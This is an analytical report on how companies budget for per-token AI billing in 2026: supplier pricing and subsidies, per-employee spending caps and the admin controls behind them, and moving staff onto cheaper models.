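Under a flat fee, a company can easily budget by multiplying the number of seats by the price and adding an allowance for new hires. This doesn't work under per-token billing, where the bill depends on how much each person uses. The old invoices don't show that, so even a company that counts its users exactly could misjudge its spending by a factor of seven.

Usage data would have helped only partly, because the bill depends so much on a few people. If one of the nine light users in the example starts working like the heavy one, the monthly bill rises from $3,020 to $5,270, with the same ten people and the same prices. A company with thousands of employees can expect some of these changes to cancel out, unless people are learning from each other how to run agents, in which case the changes mostly go in the same direction.

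It is also hard to predict who the heavy users will be. In leaked audio reported in 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, Accenture's Justice Kwak said that some internal data showed non-engineers driving token consumption, partly by converting PDFs into slides. This is one remark about one company, and engineers may well use the most tokens at a software firm. But a company that had budgeted mostly for engineers would not have planned for this use.

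The timing made all this worse. Willison thinks coding agents became really useful only with the models of November 2025, so it is unsurprising that Uber, setting its budget that year, failed to predict its demand in 2026. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at twice the price of its predecessor, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 once Willison accounted for a change in how it divides text into tokens. A company could therefore start the year on flat fees and move to per-token billing when it renewed in May, while running more agents on more expensive models. GitHub planned to show customers previews of their new bills from early May, which gave them about a month's warning.

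As a customer, Microsoft may have felt the same pressure. It cancelled most of its Claude Code licences, ostensibly so that engineers would use its own Copilot tool. The Verge reported that sources called the decision partly financial, with Microsoft's financial year ending on 30 June.

Customers now have to forecast how much AI they will use. Forrester argues that the estimate of use behind the spending commitment has replaced the seat price as the most important number in a contract. If the estimate is too high, the customer may pay for tokens nobody uses, and if it is too low, the customer pays for the excess. Forrester therefore advises negotiating the price of extra use before signing.

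### Had suppliers been subsidising their customers?

Busse thought the jump in Workato's bill showed that AI companies "have been subsidising all of our usage". Heavy users did pay far less than API rates. Willison, who describes his use as moderately heavy, paid $200 for two personal subscriptions and in 30 days used tokens that would have cost $2,180 at those rates. According to TechSpot, SemiAnalysis ran long coding and agent tasks until it hit the weekly limits, and found that a $200 personal plan from OpenAI could provide up to $14,000 worth of use, and one from Anthropic about $8,000. Few subscribers use close to that much.

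But a discount from list price loses money only if the customer pays less than the service costs to provide. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* summarises a Forbes report that Anthropic's $200 plan could consume about $5,000 of computing power a month, up from $2,000 a year earlier in an analysis by Cursor. The technology blogger Alderson is fairly confident that Forbes's sources confused retail prices with costs. Open-weight models of roughly similar size sell on OpenRouter for about a tenth of the price of Opus 4.6, and the many companies selling them are unlikely all to be losing money. At a tenth of list price, the heaviest subscriber would cost Anthropic about $500 a month, a loss of $300. The average Claude Code developer, who uses about $180 worth of tokens at list prices, would cost about $18.

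Alderson's estimate depends on a guess about the size of Opus 4.6 and leaves out the cost of training. But if running the model cost a tenth of the list price, and Workato was using seven times what it paid for, then serving Workato cost Anthropic about 70% of the old fee. Anthropic could therefore have been making money on Workato at the old fee, before training costs.

Anthropic's accounts also make it unlikely that the company sells use below cost overall. Its revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third, according to Sacra, a research firm. That spending covers more than answering customers' requests, so serving them must have cost less than 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. The figures don't show whether the old enterprise seats lost money, because many customers had left them by then.

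The evidence for a real subsidy is stronger for companies that resell other developers' models. GitHub says it "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost" (the cost of running the models) and that its old pricing was no longer sustainable. The claim is plausible, though GitHub had an incentive to make it when announcing a price change. Alderson accepts that the $5,000 figure is probably about right for Cursor, which has to pay Anthropic close to retail prices. Cursor reportedly loses money on its consumer subscriptions but makes a profit on its business plans.

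Busse's explanation is therefore probably too simple for Anthropic's business customers. Much of the subsidy for heavy users at companies like Workato may have come from other customers, who paid for seats they barely used. Forrester, more cynically, calls flat fees a "first one's free" offer, designed to attract users before a switch to metered prices. Willison suggests instead that suppliers raised prices because agents had become valuable enough that companies would pay more, even if they complained.

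## How spending caps on employees work

When a supplier charges by the token, every employee with access can add to the bill, and a cap limits how much they can add. The employer chooses the cap's unit and period, which people and tools it covers, and what happens when someone reaches it. The amount means little without these details. Tesla and Apple have both reportedly set caps of $200, but Tesla's is per week and Apple's is per day.

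### How Uber's budget ran out

Uber introduced its cap after spending an annual budget in about four months. According to *When AI Coding Budgets Break*, a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025 and had spent the tool's whole 2026 budget by about mid-April. Huang and colleagues describe the budget as covering both Claude Code and Codex. If Uber had planned to spend evenly over the year, its staff were spending about three times as much as planned.

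Uber caps each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each coding agent. Bloomberg reports that spending on one tool does not count towards the limit on another, so an employee who uses both Cursor and Claude Code can spend $3,000. The cap does not cover chat assistants. Employees can ask to exceed it, and Uber decides case by case.

A cap like this can't guarantee that Uber stays within a budget. Hyrax puts the workforce at roughly 38,000, so if everyone spent the full $1,500 on one tool, the bill would be $57 million a month. Most employees will presumably spend far less. The cap lowers the total by limiting the few who would otherwise spend much more, so the saving depends on how unequal the spending is.

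Employees' spending on AI can be very unequal. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* reports that some Microsoft employees spent between $10,000 and $28,000 a month on tokens. The median was $300, though that figure covers only a tiny share of the workforce. If the $28,000 was all spent on one tool, Uber's cap would have cut it by about 95% without affecting the median user.

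### What a cap counts

Most employers set their caps in dollars. Walmart reportedly sets its cap in tokens instead, for an in-house coding agent that Hyrax identifies as Code Puppy. Token counts are a poor guide to cost because the price per token varies so much between models and between cached input and output. A token cap makes more sense for an in-house tool because the employer can control which models the tool uses.

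Some products measure use in credits. GitHub's credits are worth one cent each, so a cap in credits is also a cap in dollars, but the value of OpenAI's credits depends on the customer's contract. Even a dollar cap may not match the invoice. For Claude in Slack, Anthropic counts use at list price and applies any negotiated discount only when it bills the customer. A company with a 10% discount and a $1,000 limit would lose access when it owed $900.

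The period a cap covers affects who reaches it. The heavy user in the earlier example completes 40 agent tasks a day at $2.88 each, or about $115 a day. That person would never reach Apple's cap of $200 a day, but would reach Tesla's $200 a week on the second day. Uber's $1,500 would last 13 working days. A colleague who gives an agent one task a day would spend about $58 a month and stay under all three caps.

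Short cap periods limit the damage from accidents. An agent left running overnight by mistake could use up a whole monthly allowance, but under a daily cap it can use only that day's. The drawback is that short periods don't suit uneven work. An engineer who needs $600 of AI use for one large job and very little for the rest of the month would fit easily under Uber's cap, but under Apple's would have to spread the job over three days or ask for permission.

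Daily and weekly caps also take more work to run. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide* listed a month as the only period for a spending limit, and OpenAI's user limits are monthly too. A company that wants a shorter period on these products has to track use itself. Anthropic's cost reports are poorly suited to this because the data usually takes about four hours to arrive, and occasionally a day. With a four-hour delay, an employee could keep using AI for half a working day after reaching a daily cap.

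### From a request to a refusal

GitHub publishes an unusually clear account of how its caps work. In GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing*, a request to Copilot that costs credits goes through these checks:

1. **The user's own budget.** An administrator can set a default for everyone, a different amount per person for each department, and an exception for any individual. The most specific one applies. If the user has spent it, Copilot blocks the request, and no other budget can override that.
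2. **The credit pool.** If the company's shared monthly credits have not run out, they cover the request at no extra cost.
3. **Permission for paid use.** Once the pool is empty, each further credit costs one cent. If the company has not allowed paid use, Copilot blocks the request here.
4. **The budget for paid use.** Copilot checks the budget of the user's cost centre, which is a group whose spending the company tracks together. Without one, it checks the budget of the organisation that supplies the user's licence, and if there is none, the budget for the whole enterprise. If money remains, the request goes through.

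If that last budget has run out, GitHub blocks the request only if an administrator has turned on a setting called "Stop usage when budget limit is reached". The setting is off by default, so the request goes through, the company keeps paying, and GitHub only sends an email notice. Caps on groups are therefore soft by default, while user budgets have no such setting and always stop use.

Suppose a company has 100 Copilot Business licences, which cost $1,900 a month and put $1,900 of credits in the pool. It gives each user a budget of $50 and sets an enterprise budget of $2,000, with the stop switched on. It can pay at most $3,900, because the enterprise budget comes on top of the licence fees. The user budgets add up to $5,000, so if everyone uses credits at the same rate, Copilot will block them all when each has used $39. This may confuse them, because their own budgets will still have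 $11 left. With the stop switched off, the user budgets alone would limit the bill to $5,000.

Cost centre budgets count only paid use, so a busy department could use up most of the pooled credits before anything counted towards its budget, leaving other departments to pay for their own use. GitHub offers a separate control that limits each cost centre to the credits its own licences contributed. A group with ten Business and five Enterprise licences would be limited to 38,500 credits, or $385.

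Once Copilot has blocked a user, the user keeps code completions but loses Copilot's other features, and Copilot doesn't switch to a cheaper model. Those features return at the next billing cycle or when an administrator raises the budget that ran out, but raising a different budget has no effect.

GitHub's advice on hard stops is inconsistent. Its page on budgets tells administrators to always turn on the stop when they create a budget. *Managing AI credits* recommends using only user budgets as hard caps and larger budgets mainly for monitoring. The second approach avoids the worst disruption, since a company-wide stop blocks light users along with heavy ones, but it limits total spending only to the sum of the user budgets, which in the example above was $1,100 more than the company meant to spend.

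### When limits conflict

Anthropic's controls have the same broad structure, with limits for the organisation, for members of a group and for individuals. An individual limit always replaces the group's, even if it is lower, according to Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide*. If an administrator gives someone an individual limit of $300 and the group's limit later rises to $500, that person's limit stays at $300 until someone changes it. When someone belongs to two groups, Anthropic lets the company choose whether the higher or the lower limit applies, whereas OpenAI always applies the higher one.

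The absence of a limit can be confusing too. At Anthropic, if a member has no individual or group limit, only the organisation's ceiling restricts their spending. In OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, "No limit" has two meanings. For the whole company's extra spending, it means that no cap applies. For a group, it means that members fall back to the company's default limit, so an administrator who chose it for a research team would not exempt the team from that default.

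Neither supplier's caps are exact, because nobody knows what a task will cost until it ends. OpenAI lets a task that starts under the limit finish even if it goes over. A single $2.88 task would exceed the limit by a trivial amount, but someone with 20 such tasks in progress could exceed it by nearly $58, and longer tasks would cost more.

Caps on individual employees don't cover all AI use, so a company that sets one for every person can still get a large bill. When employees use Claude in a shared Slack channel, Anthropic bills the company instead of the person, so individual and group limits don't apply. The company has to set a separate limit for Slack. OpenAI likewise keeps the cap on ChatGPT separate from spending through its API.

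### Warnings and requests for more

A warning helps only if it arrives early enough to act on. Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* describes notices sent to employees at 75% and 95% of their own limit, and to administrators at 75% and 90% of the organisation's. With a $1,500 limit and spending of $115 a day, the heavy user has a little over three days left after the 75% notice, but less than a day after the 95% notice, when $75 remains.

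When Claude users ask for a higher spending cap, the request goes to the administrators of the company's account, but someone else usually holds the budget. Anthropic warns that requests can therefore wait days for a decision, and says that large companies often use their own ticketing systems instead. It recommends agreeing in advance which increases an administrator can approve alone and which need the budget holder's approval.

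An employee's request for a higher limit doesn't include an amount, so the approver has to choose one, using the employee's current limit and spending as a guide. If the approver refuses, Claude hides the employee's request button for 30 days. An employee with a monthly cap therefore effectively can't ask again until the next month, although an administrator can still raise the limit without a request.

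Approvals can also weaken a cap over time. At Anthropic, the approved amount becomes the person's own monthly limit, so an increase meant for one busy month stays in place until someone removes it. OpenAI lets the approver choose between a permanent increase and one that expires at the end of the period. A temporary increase seems the better default for a one-off project.

A company's first cap is mostly guesswork. Anthropic suggests basing a group's cap on its typical member and making exceptions for the few who need more. If the company has no usage history, it can start with a tight cap and treat requests for more as evidence of what people need. Anthropic also tells administrators that people at their limit are "often your top adopters", and that the limit should rise if their work is valuable. That may be true, but Anthropic earns more when customers raise their caps.

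### The caps companies have chosen

The table converts daily and weekly caps to monthly amounts, assuming 21 working days and 52/12 weeks in a month. It includes several companies that Huang and colleagues interviewed but did not name.

| Company | Cap per person | Dollars per month | Who and what it covers | At the cap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | $1,500 a month per tool | $1,500 per tool | All employees; coding agents only | Exceptions by permission | Confirmed by the company |
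| Atlassian | $500 to $2,000 a month | $500 to $2,000 | Research and development staff; four AI products combined | Use stops; employees can request more | Company confirmed budgets by role; amounts from a press report |
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day, down from $300 | $200 × 21 = $4,200, down from $6,300 | Use of AI models | Senior leaders approve more | Unnamed sources |
| Apple, many other groups | $100 a day, with cuts to $25 planned for some teams | $100 × 21 = $2,100; $25 × 21 = $525 | Use of AI models | Senior leaders approve more | Unnamed sources |
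| Tesla | $200 a week | $200 × 52 ÷ 12 = $867 | Staff spending on AI | Permission needed | Leaked memo |
| Salesforce | $100, $500 or $1,000 a month | $100 to $1,000 | Sales, customer success and services staff | Three levels of approval | Leaked memo |
| JPMorgan | $2,000 a month | $2,000 | Some Claude Code users | Not reported | Press report |
| Coinbase | $500 to $5,000 a week | × 52 ÷ 12 = $2,167 to $21,667 | Some staff | Not reported | Press report |
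| Samsara | Not reported | Unknown | Some non-technical staff | Not reported | Confirmed by a named executive |
| Compass | Not reported | Unknown | Every engineer | Not reported | Confirmed by a named executive |
| Walmart | Not reported | Unknown | In-house coding agent | Not reported | Press reports |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month | $2,000 | Employees | Not reported | Unnamed sources |
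| Aerospace manufacturer | $250 a month | $250 | Employees | Hard cap; employees can now request more | Unnamed company |
| Pharmaceutical company | $500 a month | $500 | Employees | Hard cap | Unnamed company |
| Cybersecurity company | $800 a month for junior staff, $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff | $800 to $4,000 | Developers and data scientists | Soft cap; manager talks to the employee | Unnamed company |

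After conversion, Apple's reduced cap for engineers, which press coverage presented as cost-cutting, is still almost five times Tesla's and more than twice Atlassian's highest. Uber sets a separate allowance for each coding agent, so an engineer there would have to use up the allowances for three agents to spend more than Apple allows.

Most of these caps are well above ordinary use. Huang and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code costs an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month, and that only 10% of users spend more than $30 a day. Tesla's cap works out at $40 per working day, so at a typical company it would affect fewer than one developer in ten. But according to PYMNTS's *Tesla Pumps Brakes on In-House AI Usage* (2026), which summarises The Information, two people familiar with the figures said that Tesla's software engineers had often used thousands of dollars'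 worth of tokens a week. The cap was a cut of at least 80% for engineers who used that much.

Atlassian's wallets avoid a weakness of Uber's cap. An Uber employee who runs out of one tool can switch to another, even if it is poorly suited to the job. An Atlassian employee has one budget for four products, so switching gains nothing unless the other product is cheaper. According to Human Resources Director's *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees*, a spokesperson described the wallets as an increase in what staff could spend. The wallets could both cap spending and raise the amount allowed if, for instance, employees previously had smaller limits on each product. But the spokesperson gave no earlier figures, so it is hard to say how generous the wallets are.

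Salesforce has the most detailed approval rules. Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) describes a memo from Miguel Milano, the chief operating officer, to the sales, customer success and services divisions. Technical sales roles get $1,000 a month, technical roles in the other divisions get $500, and non-technical sales roles get $100. A Slack alert warns employees as they approach their limit. A second-line manager can approve spending up to 20% over the limit. Beyond that, the employee has to justify the return on the spending, and anything over three times the limit needs approval from the head of the division and the finance department.

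This design puts the most scrutiny on large requests, which makes sense if a few people account for most of the cost. It works less well for small budgets. A non-technical seller on $100 a month who wants another $25 has to make a case for the return on it, and the time that takes could easily cost more than the tokens. There may be few such cases, since Milano told staff that even heavy users typically spend under $100 a month, although some had spent thousands. Milano also wrote that a pilot team was "well under budget by month two with no drop in output". The memo is not a neutral source on the pilot's success, and the report of it doesn't explain how Salesforce measured output.

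Salesforce told Business Insider that it has no companywide budgets for individuals and lets team leaders decide. That is compatible with the memo, which covers only three divisions. In countries with works councils, which represent employees in dealings with management, managers see only a team's combined spending, so they would find it hard to hold any one person to a limit.

Unlike with Apple and Tesla, named executives confirmed the policies at Samsara and Compass, but no amounts were reported. Samsara tracks its AI spending daily, and its chief information officer, Stephen Franchetti, told Kell that the company took "a while to settle on the right caps". Franchetti argues that a cap gives employees some control, because they can decide which models to spend it on. Samsara focuses its caps on non-technical staff, which prevents waste among people who rarely need expensive models, but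 it gives more freedom to research and development, which probably accounts for much of its AI spending. Compass's budgets may be reminders that don't stop anyone from spending more.

### Soft caps

The cybersecurity company in the table alerts a manager when someone exceeds their allowance, and the manager talks to the employee instead of cutting them off. Huang and colleagues regard soft caps like this as the mark of the most mature companies. Soft caps avoid a serious problem with hard caps, which block valuable work along with waste. When the aerospace manufacturer introduced its $250 limit, some heavy users spent it in four days and at first had no way to ask for more. They went without their tools for about 17 of the month's 21 working days.

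A soft cap depends on the manager, though. The employee has already spent the money by the time they talk, and a manager who doesn't understand the work, or doesn't pay for it, has little reason to object. Spending also continues until the manager responds. If the manager of the heavy user in the example took a week, the user would spend another $576. That is tolerable for most employees, but the Microsoft employee who spent $28,000 in 28 days would spend about $7,000 in that week.

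A hard cap works much like a soft one when employees can easily get permission to exceed it. Salesforce once let employees exceed their limits on coding tools by pressing a button, so the nominally hard cap barely restricted them. A travel-technology company interviewed by Huang and colleagues gives most employees $200 a month but raises the limit to tens of thousands of dollars for some, depending on role and seniority.

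A few companies control access to AI tools instead of capping spending. Huang and colleagues found this mainly in finance, where many firms restrict staff to Microsoft's AI tools and cost is not yet a concern. Anthropic recommends a milder version, in which only the teams most likely to benefit get Claude Code at first. This prevents unexpected costs from people who never needed an agent, but it doesn't limit heavy use by those who have one.

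### Budgets held by groups instead of people

An employer can also give a group a shared budget, or pool. In Anthropic's version, every request counts against both the pool and the member's own limit, if they have one. A member can't make more requests once either runs out, unless another pool is available to them. Administrators who manage billing get emails when the group has used 50%, 75%, 95% and 100% of its pool.

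The earlier team of ten shows the advantage of a shared budget. Nine people spend about $58 a month each on tokens and one spends about $2,300, so a shared budget of $3,000 covers the total of roughly $2,820. If the company divided the same $3,000 into ten caps of $300, the heavy user would run out on the third working day, and about $2,200 would go unspent. But if the heavy user doubled their usage, the shared budget would run out on the twelfth working day, and the nine light users would lose access too. An individual limit of, say, $2,400 alongside the shared budget would prevent that.

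Meta may have chosen something similar. In June it warned employees that token budgets, "allocations" and other controls were coming, according to Human Resources Director. The word "allocations" suggests dividing a total among teams, but the article doesn't explain who would hold them or how large they would be. The Information reports that Meta's limits apply to spending on Anthropic and other providers. If so, employees may be able to use Meta's own models without drawing on their allowance. That would reduce what Meta pays suppliers, but not the cost of running its own computers.

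Yum Brands asks the heads of its business units to manage digital spending as they would a department's headcount. Its technology chief, Jim Dausch, told Kell that the aim was to make sure AI "isn't just an IT line item". The person who benefits from the AI then also pays for it, and can weigh it against hiring. When the IT department pays, other managers have no reason to economise. The comparison with headcount is imperfect, because a manager knows what a new employee will cost for the year, whereas an existing employee's AI use can multiply without anyone approving it. Dausch describes Yum's policy as advice backed by training, and doesn't mention a cap.

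A large American airline ties its budgets to projects. Huang and colleagues report that its finance team estimates the revenue a project will bring in and sets aside a percentage for expenses. That money used to cover costs such as travel and contractors, and must now cover tokens too. If a project is expected to bring in $2 million and the finance team allows 5%, the project has $100,000 for all its expenses. Its manager can spend more on AI and less on contractors, or the reverse. Individual caps don't account for a project's value, so they limit AI use on profitable and pointless projects alike.

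The rule's weak point is the revenue forecast. A manager who wants more tokens can predict more revenue, and the airline will learn only later whether the prediction was right. Maintenance and security work may bring in no directly traceable revenue, so a strict version of the rule would give that work no tokens.

### Accenture's $29

From 1 October 2026, Accenture pays centrally for only $29 of Claude use per person per month. Employees must find a project or team to pay for the rest, according to an internal notice quoted in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026). They charge the extra use to that project or team by supplying its Work Breakdown Structure code, which Accenture uses to assign costs. Some employees have a Premium plan that includes $250 of use a week, or about $1,080 a month, but many don't.

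Accenture says the $29 figure is not a firm limit, and told Forbes that it "was used to demonstrate one part of the funding approach" (quoted by Waterschoot). An employee can spend many times more if their project agrees to pay, so listing $29 as Accenture's cap would be misleading.

For an employee without a project that will pay, however, the allowance works much like a low cap. At $2.88 per task, $29 pays for ten agent tasks a month, so the light user in the example, who runs one task per working day, would run out halfway through the month. An employee whose project pays could still lose access, because Accenture reviews licences periodically and may reassign them, according to the notice.

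Charging projects makes each one account for the AI it uses, and a consulting firm may be able to pass the cost on to the client. This works best when the work is for a single client. One employee told colleagues that they spent $500 to $1,000 a month building a tool for several of Accenture's clients, which no single project is the obvious one to pay for. Charging projects also gives people a reason to move costs back to the company's central budget. Another employee, who used more than $500 of AI a month, asked how to speed up an upgrade to Premium because of the effect on project costs. If Accenture grants many such upgrades, its projects will look cheaper while the company's total bill stays the same.

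Charging AI use to projects also requires accurate records. Anthropic is testing tags that assign Claude spending to a project code, but they don't cover every Claude product, and the totals may not match the invoice. A company that bills clients from those records would have to reconcile any difference itself.

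## Steering employees to cheaper models

A company can cut its AI bill without reducing use by moving work to models that cost less per token. Some companies train employees to choose those models, some make a cheaper model the default, and some remove the expensive ones. Employees still choose among the available models under all of these approaches, whereas a router chooses a model for each request. A few large technology companies can also replace outside suppliers' tools with their own.

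### What a switch can save

The table shows the list prices of four Anthropic models in dollars per million tokens, taken from Anthropic's *Pricing*, *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Haiku 5.5*. The last column gives the cost of the fifty-step agent task from the earlier example, which cost $2.88 on Opus 4.6.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $2.61 |
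| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $1.64 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.82 |
| Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.11, using both rates |
| Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 | $0.05 | $2.50 | |

Fable costs 80 times as much as Haiku's lower rate for new input, but only about 23 times as much as Haiku for the agent task. Most of the task's tokens are cached text, for which Anthropic charges the same $0.20 on Fable as on Opus. Haiku's price also rises fivefold once the context passes 100,000 tokens, which happens after step 41 in this task. On Haiku, the last nine steps cost more than the first 41 combined.

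The ten programmers in the earlier example complete 980 of these tasks a month, which would cost about $1,610 on Opus 5.5. If 80% of their tokens moved to a cheaper model, the saving would be:

share of tokens moved × (1 − cheaper model's cost ÷ current model's cost)

Switching to Sonnet would save 0.8 × (1 − 0.5), or 40%, and reduce the bill to about $960. Switching to Haiku would reduce the original bill by about three-quarters, to $410, if Haiku could do the work in the same number of steps.

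The savings depend heavily on which employees switch. If only the heavy user moved from Opus to Sonnet, the company would save 41%. If only the nine light users moved, it would save 9%, because they account for just 18% of the team's tokens.

### Training

Yum noticed earlier in 2026 that its token use and AI expenses were rising. Kell reports that the company responded with more training on how to use the models, because its digital chief, Jim Dausch, thinks basic models could handle up to 95% of tasks.

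Cigna's approved models include small ones and earlier, cheaper versions of large ones. Few employees could compare more than 70 models, so they need a simple rule or a short list. Katya Andresen, Cigna's chief data, digital and AI officer, says total spending has risen more slowly than token use, and credits the variety of models. That is plausible, but the average price American businesses paid per token was falling after March, so Cigna's spending might have grown more slowly than its use even if nobody had switched models.

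Employers can't always rely on suppliers' advice when training staff to choose models. On its price page, Anthropic suggests that developers building agents use Opus for the hardest reasoning, Sonnet for most software in live use and Haiku for simple work. On its page for Fable 5.2, it recommends that customers in general start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. An employer could easily read the first page as advice to use Sonnet and the second as advice to use Opus, which costs twice as much.

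Training also has to reach people outside engineering. At Workato, the software company whose bill rose sevenfold in a day, employees use Claude to plan marketing events, help with sales outreach and prepare quarterly reviews, according to LeadDev. Some of this work probably doesn't need a frontier model, but the employees may never have thought about which model they use.

The main weakness of training employees to use cheaper models is that they gain little from doing so. If a cheaper model makes a mistake, the employee has to fix it, while the employer keeps the saving. A cap gives employees a reason to switch, because they can do more with a fixed allowance on a cheaper model.

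### Defaults

Changing the default model affects every employee who doesn't choose one. The travel-technology company that Huang and colleagues interviewed recently changed its default Claude model from Opus to Sonnet for all 1,500 employees, 800 of them engineers. Opus is still available, but employees now have to select it. The company spends a little under $10 million a year on AI, or about $550 per employee per month.

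Huang and colleagues don't report how much the change saved. At current prices, it could save at most half of what the company spent on Opus, and only if nobody switched back. Engineers who run agents all day and have strong opinions about models are probably the most likely to switch back. They also tend to account for most of the cost, so a default could change most employees' behaviour and still reduce the bill only modestly.

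Microsoft has also made a cheaper model the default for its engineers, according to Workday's *How Enterprise AI Pricing Outgrew its Token Phase*, which doesn't name the model. Workday, which sells business software, is summarising an internal Microsoft message, so the evidence is second-hand.

A stricter approach is to make employees justify using the expensive model. The communications company 8x8 may eventually ask staff to prove that they need a newer Claude model that costs about 1.7 times as much as an earlier one, according to AI Directory's *companies track ai token costs as chatbot use grows*. This would work if each person had to make the case once, but not for every task, because Opus costs 82 cents more than Sonnet on the fifty-step task, which is less than a minute's pay for someone who costs $60 an hour.

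### Removing models

The bank Citi disabled Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 24 June 2026, according to an internal email obtained by 404 Media and summarised in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (Nolan, 2026). The email said that these models used many more credits per interaction and had been "the primary driver of elevated enterprise consumption". Citi had already asked employees to choose less powerful models unless they really needed the others.

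Citi also told staff which models to use for which tasks. It recommended GPT-5.3-Codex for simple questions and generating code, and more powerful models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 for architectural reasoning, which means deciding how the parts of a software system should fit together. The guide is short enough to remember, but it leaves a lot to employees' judgement, since generating code can mean writing anything from one function to a whole application.

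Nolan writes that Citi completely shut off the latest Claude and ChatGPT models, but that description may be too broad. The email refers to "AI Credits" shared across the organisation, and Citi was reacting to a June change to usage-based billing. Both details match GitHub Copilot. If the email was about Copilot, employees may still have had the same models in other tools.

Removing expensive models, unlike making a cheaper one the default, affects heavy users as much as everyone else. But the saving is smaller than the removed models' share of the bill, because employees will do much of the same work on other models. If the three models had accounted for 70% of Citi's credits, and all that work had moved to models that cost half as much, the bill would have fallen by 35%. Employees also lose the expensive models for the few tasks that justified their price.

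A company can avoid some of that harm by removing models only for certain teams. Software from the vendor Merge, for example, lets an administrator choose which models each team can use. According to emails reported by 404 Media, some companies are cutting off models altogether, while others plead with workers to use less powerful ones.

The aerospace manufacturer with the $250 monthly cap turned off Opus 4.8 and also "fast mode", which it considered unnecessary. Fast mode runs the same model faster, and Anthropic charges double for it on Opus 5.5. Removing it is one of the least harmful restrictions, because employees only have to wait longer. It can do more harm when an engineer is watching the agent work, because the engineer's time may cost more than the tokens.

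### In-house tools and open-weight models

*Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026), citing The Verge, reports that Microsoft cancelled most of its Claude Code licences in May and moved the engineers to GitHub Copilot CLI, a version of Copilot that runs in a text terminal. The move changed the engineers' tool but not necessarily their model, because GitHub resells other developers' models through Copilot. Engineers can still use Claude there, and Microsoft still has to pay Anthropic when they do.

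Microsoft would save more if its engineers used its own models. According to the blogger Prabhakar, it launched seven at its 2026 developer conference, including MAI-Code-1-Flash, a rival to Claude Code, and MAI-Thinking-1, which matches Opus 4.6 on a difficult coding benchmark. It is unclear how much of its engineers' work runs on these models.

The evidence about Meta is weaker. Meta launched its first AI coding agent in early August, and Kell describes the launch as an attempt to earn more revenue from AI, not to replace Claude for Meta's staff. Meta's caps may give employees a reason to switch to the in-house agent, but there is no good evidence that Meta has required them to.

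Companies that don't develop AI can get some of the same independence from open-weight models. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, were far cheaper than leading models in June. Their lowest price was 18 cents per million tokens, while leading models averaged $4, according to a Citi note quoted in a Reuters article on Inside Retail. Open-source models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 34% in January to 65% in June, according to the same note. OpenRouter's customers are mainly start-ups and app developers, and Reuters reported that security concerns have held back Chinese models in large businesses.

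The 22-fold price gap overstates the saving. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, which tested models from 2025, found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. At four times the tokens, the cost gap shrinks to less than sixfold. Anthropic has also cut prices since June, and Haiku 5.5 now costs 10 cents per million tokens of new input for shorter prompts and 50 cents per million tokens of output.

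A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines and pay no supplier for tokens. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August, is small enough to run on a laptop. The company still has to pay for hardware, electricity and people to maintain the system, whether or not anyone uses it. An outside host charging 18 cents per million tokens would bill the team of ten about $610 a month for its 3.4 billion tokens. Running the model in-house would save money only if it cost less than that, which is difficult for a small team.

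Privacy is often a better reason than cost to steer employees to cheaper models. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that customers of the leading AI developers hand over proprietary data in addition to paying for tokens. Nadella was promoting Microsoft's alternative, but a model that a company runs on its own machines does keep the data there. That removes one of the security objections to Chinese models, though the model itself might still be untrustworthy.

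### Can cheaper models handle 95% of tasks?

Dausch's 95% is an estimate, and Kell doesn't mention any measurement behind it. According to the Reuters article, Nadella and the heads of Palo Alto Networks and Coinbase also think smaller, cheaper models can handle a large share of corporate needs, but none of them appears to have given a comparable figure. Microsoft also sells such models.

Even if Dausch is right, 95% of tasks could account for a tiny share of the cost. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 95 are chat questions of 500 tokens each and five are fifty-step agent tasks. The chat questions would account for 0.3% of the tokens, so moving all of them to a cheaper model would save almost nothing. This matters less for Yum, where token spending is still small, than for a company with many software engineers.

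Benchmarks give some idea of how much an expensive model adds. Anthropic published these scores for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token of new input and output:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operating a computer | 89.3% | 87.2% | 2.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 49.1% | 45.5% | 3.6 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office work | 66.1% | 61.2% | 4.9 |
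| FrontierSWE v2 | Coding | 69.9% | 62.3% | 7.6 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4% | 42.5% | 8.9 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.0 |

If each score is a success rate and Fable succeeds at every task Opus can do, the gap between their scores is the share of tasks that only Fable completes. On most of these benchmarks, paying more for Fable would then make no difference on more than 90% of tasks, including those that both models fail. The exception is the Remote Labor Index, on which Fable completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus. On AA-Briefcase, Opus had a slightly higher Elo rating (1800 to 1785) despite its lower score.

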